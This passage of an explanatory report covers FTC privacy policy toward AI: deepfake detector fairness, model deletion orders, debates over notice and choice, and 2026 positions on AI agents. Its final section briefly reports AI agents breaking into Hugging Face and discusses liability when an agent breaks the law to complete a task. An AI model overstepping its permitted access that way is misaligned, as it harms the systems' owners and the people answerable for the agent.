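False alarms also affect some people more than others. Brown and Russell cite a 2021 study in which one detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of real videos of women and 7.7% of real videos of men. Most videos on social media are real, so even a modest false alarm rate can cast suspicion on many people.

Part of the cause is that some groups appear less often in training data. A detector normally learns by minimizing its average error, and it can do that while performing badly on a small group. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, changed what the detector minimizes. Their first method, which does not require information about anyone's race or gender, minimizes the average error on only the hardest examples, say the worst 10%. If every group makes up at least 10% of the data, no group's average error can exceed the average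 error on those examples, so reducing that average lowers the limit for every group.

The second method uses race and gender labels to calculate the error for each group, then concentrates on the groups with the highest error. Within each group, it also emphasizes the hardest examples, because the data contain unequal numbers of real and fake ones.

The researchers compared false alarm rates across eight combinations of race and gender. With ordinary training, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 24 percentage points over five runs. It fell to 13.8 points with the first method and 11.5 with the second, although the first method's results varied a lot between runs. The overall false alarm rate dropped from 19% to 13% and 12%, respectively, and the detector still caught about 95% of fakes. In a separate comparison, the simpler remedy of discarding data until every group was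 the same size widened the gap from 17.9 to 28.9 points because it left too little training data.

The gap also shrank on another dataset, Celeb-DF, but the share of fakes that the detector missed rose from 4% to 13% with the first method and 15% with the second. Ju and colleagues had tuned the methods to reduce differences in false alarms. They found that the detector caught more fakes when they tuned for a broader measure of fairness.

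They also trained and tested each detector on the same dataset, which is easier than detecting unfamiliar fakes. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) compared both methods with a newer one on four datasets. Ju's first method had a detection score of 94.7% on one dataset but only 60.3% on another, probably because the detector had not trained on the second. The newer method was fairer on most measures and detected fakes better.

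Retraining is also impractical for an organization that buys its detector from someone else. Brown and Russell leave the detector unchanged and add a small program that corrects its scores, using a numerical summary of each face from existing face recognition software. This narrowed the gaps between groups and usually preserved or improved accuracy. The program does not need race or gender labels, but the summaries encode much of the same information, and the program works partly by inferring that information from people's faces.

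## How did Nguyen and other FTC officials connect AI to data collection?

Looking beyond individual PrivacyCon studies, FTC officials worried that AI could give companies another reason to collect personal data and keep it longer, and they doubted that privacy notices would restrain anyone. So they wanted the agency to examine how companies make money and to order remedies that take away whatever a company gained by breaking the law. Nguyen and Khan made parts of this argument at different times in 2024, mostly at events other than PrivacyCon.

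### A new reason to collect data

On 25 January 2024 Nguyen opened the FTC's Tech Summit on AI, an online event that her office had organized. According to the FTC (2024) transcript, she said the speed and scale of generative AI could magnify the ways companies "collect, use, and abuse user data". As one example, she said companies can train algorithms on people's voice recordings and videos.

Khan spoke next. She said targeted advertising had already given companies an incentive to collect data endlessly, and that training AI models could strengthen it. She also connected privacy to competition, saying that companies can gain market power by violating people's privacy and that this power makes it easier for them to break consumer protection law.

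She returned to the subject six weeks later at PrivacyCon. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that she said model training could lead firms to collect a lot of user data. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya applied the same reasoning to how long companies keep data. He said data has value to a company whether it is used for advertising or for training a model, so the FTC would be sceptical of claims that a company needed to keep it for long periods.

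FTC staff had already raised this concern in their call for research. The FTC asked about scraping, the people whose data trains AI, and what safeguards companies should adopt for AI tools "and the data collection practices that fuel them". It also presented algorithmic deletion as a way to avoid giving companies an incentive to break the law.

In September 2024 Nguyen extended the argument to data breaches in a speech to computer security researchers in Pittsburgh, speaking for herself and not the FTC. In *Breaking the Cycle*, Nguyen (2024) said that generative AI may give companies more incentive to amass data, and that attackers can use the same technology to automate phishing. When a company stores more data, a breach can expose more of it. She acknowledged that the evidence on whether breaches are becoming more common is mixed.

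Khan and Nguyen both hedged with "could" or "may", and neither gave a figure for how much extra data companies collect because of AI. The incentive is plausible, but its strength probably varies a lot. A company that trains a model on public web pages has less use for its customers' records than one that wants to recognize their faces or voices.

### Why Nguyen rejected notice and choice

Under notice and choice, a company discloses what it does with data and users decide whether to accept. Nguyen, again speaking for herself, made her main case against this approach in a June 2024 keynote at an academic conference on fairness and accountability in Rio de Janeiro. In *The Great Doing*, Nguyen (2024) said that notice and choice "is broken and has failed", which she had learned partly from years of designing consent screens.

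She raised some familiar objections to notices, saying that they leave users to work out complicated practices for themselves and give them an illusion of control. She cited research suggesting that thousands of websites in the EU may be overriding people's consent choices by claiming a legitimate business interest.

Nguyen's more distinctive objection was that disclosure does not change what is profitable. Many technology companies get their economic power from data, so they design their sign-up screens and apps to keep people using the product. She compared disclosure to stripping the paint off a ship and finding the hull corroding. She thought notice and choice had made things worse by emboldening companies to collect more data.

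She therefore wanted the FTC to act further "upstream", on the businesses and practices that lead to the harm. One example was InMarket, a data broker that sorted people into nearly 2,000 advertising audiences, including one called "wealthy and not healthy". The FTC prohibited it from selling products that use sensitive location data to target people. In her September speech, Nguyen described three kinds of upstream remedy: limits on how much data companies collect and how long they keep it, firm restrictions on sensitive uses, and the deletion of models.

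### Model deletion

The FTC's case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, shows why the agency started ordering companies to delete models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled people about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. If the company had only had to delete the photos, it could have kept using any facial recognition software it had built with them. So the FTC finalized an order in May 2021 that required Everalbum to destroy the models and algorithms too.

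In Pittsburgh, Nguyen explained in general terms that illegal data collection is hard to deter because it can bring a company considerable benefits. Deleting the model removes one of those benefits.

The remedy predates Khan's time as chair, which began in June 2021. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, traces it to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data. That order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. As of June 2024, according to Nguyen, the agency had recently brought nearly a dozen more cases with deletion orders.

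Because of the words "in part", a company might have to destroy a large model built mostly from lawful data if a small share of its training data was unlawful. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) discusses the growing use of deletion orders by regulators and private litigants, and notes the argument that they deter violations and help to manage continuing harm. But an early version of the article, *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024), argued that deletion would often be disproportionate and contrary to law, and gave the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as an example.

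Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, criticises deletion for a different reason. The FTC first ordered it when a company had allegedly collected training data unlawfully, but regulators and litigants now also seek it when the harm comes from how somebody uses a model. Lee concludes that deletion is often inappropriate. Rite Aid, which is on Nguyen's list of deletion cases, seems to be at least partly a case about use. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. The agency also banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, which addresses the false accusations more directly than deletion does.

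### Children's voice recordings

In May 2023, the FTC and the Department of Justice charged Amazon with violating children's privacy law through Alexa. They alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. According to Nguyen, they also alleged that the company deceived parents and other users about its deletion practices.

The resulting order required Amazon to delete data from inactive users and banned it from using unlawfully kept location data and children's voice recordings to train or improve its algorithms. This remedy is narrower than the one in Everalbum because it restricts the data Amazon can use in its algorithms but does not require the company to scrap Alexa.

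The case also shows why officials cared so much about retention. A parent who asks for a recording to be deleted is using a choice the company offered, and notice and choice only works if the company deletes the recording as promised. As long as the company keeps the recording, it can also train AI models on it.

### What Nguyen wrote about remedies in 2025

After leaving the FTC, Nguyen wrote about this approach with Khan and Samuel Levine, who had run the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection. In *After Notice and Choice* (Khan, Levine and Nguyen, 2025), they argue that the FTC relied on self-regulation for much of its history, and so helped to create an economy in which data abuse became routine. They present the orders from Khan's term as a "durable blueprint" that includes limits on collecting and sharing data and remedies meant to deter violations.

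Nguyen then helped turn this into practical material for other enforcers. *Remedies for Tech-Related Harms Chapter 1* (Nguyen, Meyer, et al., 2025) collects examples of bans from federal and state orders, and *Remedies for Tech-Related Harms Chapter 2* (Nguyen, Meyer, et al., 2025) covers restrictions on disclosing or selling data. According to the Georgetown Law Tech Institute's *Insights* page, the series points policymakers to specific cases and to wording they can consider for their own orders.

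Nguyen still supported some forms of transparency. In November 2025 she, Erie Meyer and Levine criticized OpenAI for publishing only occasional safety figures, based on measures it had chosen itself. They wanted real-time safety data and consistent criteria so that the public could tell whether harms were declining. Such disclosure is meant to let outsiders check on a company, whereas a privacy notice presents terms for each user to accept.

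### Objections from Holyoak and Ferguson

Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, thought the FTC under Khan was going beyond the powers Congress had given it. Holyoak gave her own views in a speech to the advertising industry on 17 September 2024, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (Holyoak, 2024). Even so, she agreed with parts of Nguyen's case. She accepted that targeted advertising creates "powerful incentives" to collect and keep data. She had never read a whole privacy policy herself, and she accepted that the FTC had relied too heavily on "the fiction of informed consent".

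But she did not think this justified abandoning notice and choice. People have different privacy preferences, and she suggested that letting them choose, though flawed, might be better than the alternatives. She preferred to improve notice and choice through better default settings, clearer notices and more competition over privacy, with some firm protections where appropriate. She also pointed out that the "bans" in recent FTC orders often had exceptions for users who consented, so the agency had not moved as far from notice and choice as it claimed.

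One of her sources was a PrivacyCon 2024 study in which Timo Müller-Tribbensee and his colleagues found that most people chose tracking when the alternative was to pay for online content. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that the researchers had not offered a third option, free content with ads that do not depend on personal data. That is a serious gap, because people who accept tracking to avoid paying may still dislike it.

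Nguyen's best argument was that companies could get around data minimization, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs to provide its service, by redefining the service. She gave the example of a free fashion blog, which does not need personal data. Its owner could redefine the service as a blog that is free because it shows targeted ads or sells its readers' data, and the principle would then allow nearly any collection. An AI company could do the same by describing its service as one that learns from its users. A flat ban on selling health data for advertising is harder to evade this way, which may be one reason Nguyen wanted restrictions on particular uses as well as limits on collection.

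On AI, Holyoak supported action against fraud and false claims about products. She opposed general rules without better evidence because she thought regulators who act before they understand a problem are likely to get it wrong. Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because smaller rivals may not be able to afford to comply. She said that "the Commission is not Congress" but that she would enforce rules for AI if Congress wanted them.

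Ferguson objected to the FTC's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* summarizes his dissent, which Holyoak joined. Ferguson argued that an unfairness case requires proof of a substantial injury that people cannot avoid. In his view, the FTC was punishing a developer because other people might misuse a tool with many purposes, and this would discourage innovation. His objection to holding developers liable for others' misuse has less bearing on Everalbum or Alexa, where the FTC accused the companies of mishandling data themselves.

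Khan and colleagues reply that the FTC's existing power to prohibit unfair practices is broad enough. They blame the agency's earlier caution on a "cramped view" of its authority and an outdated belief that markets correct themselves. They also say several of their reforms won support from both parties, which Holyoak's speech partly supports. She cited the Alexa case as an example of a harm the FTC can address, and supported action over sensitive location data. The law professor Mark Lemley also thinks they are right to move beyond consent. He writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the consent model "in droves" because the evidence suggests it does very little to protect privacy.

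That evidence does not settle what the FTC may do instead. The unfairness test already requires weighing harm against benefits, so both sides have to compare the two. They disagree about how much proof the agency needs before it acts.

### Measuring harms and benefits

Under Ferguson, the FTC soon began to remove material from Khan's term. According to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which draws on reporting by Wired, the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025. In August and September, it removed three staff posts about AI. Two were about harm to consumers, and the third argued for models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are open to the public. Removing the third was odd because the Trump administration's own AI plan also encouraged open models. Deleting a post does not change the law or cancel an order, but by the end of 2025 the FTC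 had also vacated the Rytr settlement, which Ferguson had opposed.

On 26 February 2026 the FTC held a workshop on how to measure the injuries and benefits from using consumer data. Its previous workshop on the subject was in December 2017. The four announced topics included data breaches and the costs and benefits of advertising, but not AI, though the questions also apply to AI training.

Ferguson asked how the FTC should value personal data, and how it can identify harm when people often do not know what companies collect. He also asked how its decisions could survive in court without a good understanding of both harms and benefits, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits*. Nils Wernerfelt of Northwestern University presented evidence that privacy protections such as Apple's limits on tracking by apps had raised the median advertiser's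 cost of gaining a customer by 37%, and that small businesses bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

Alessandro Acquisti of MIT replied that ordinary economic tools may miss much of the harm, because it is widespread, takes many forms and is often intangible. He suggested also considering people's rights and the effects of data use on third parties. Daniel Wood, an FTC economist, noted that a fairly small group of people with strong preferences accounts for a disproportionate share of the measured value of privacy, so the agency should check how a policy affects those people.

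Model training makes this kind of measurement especially hard. One person's photo adds very little to a facial recognition model, and that person may never notice any harm, but the finished model could be worth a lot. If regulators count only losses that individuals can put a monetary value on, they will probably find in the company's favour too often.

The FTC does not appear to have held a PrivacyCon, or issued a call for research for one, since March 2024. It still holds other research conferences. For example, its economists invited papers for a meeting on marketing and public policy in March 2026, according to the FTC's *Call for Papers*. They had held meetings in that series in 2016 and 2024, so it was not a replacement for PrivacyCon.

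### The FTC's position on AI agents

On 1 July 2026, Ferguson's FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Under it, a developer would probably be deceiving customers if it steered a model's answers towards goals they did not expect. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the FTC had not identified a single deceived consumer. Ferguson himself has made a similar complaint about acting before anyone has demonstrated harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government should not make itself the judge of what is true.

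The FTC then turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said existing law covered such incidents and that it was too early for new legislation. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this could help companies escape blame for what their tools do. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his view that responsibility lies with the humans who operate the agents.

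This is compatible with his dissent in Rytr, where customers would have been the ones posting the fake reviews. The case is simpler when an agent breaks into a website during testing by its developer. It is less clear whom he would hold responsible if a customer gave an agent a harmless instruction and the agent broke the law to carry it out.

By early October the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI systems for safety. The investigation reportedly covers how the companies handle consumer data and control their agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The agency planned to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Khan wanted Congress to help regulate AI. She dismissed a voluntary "constitution" that AI leaders had signed and called self-regulation by big technology companies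 "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing US law fully covers agents that act on their own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the main federal hacking law applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. Prosecutors may struggle to prove intent if an agent breaks in and nobody meant it to. The FTC, however, does not have to prove intent in an unfairness case.
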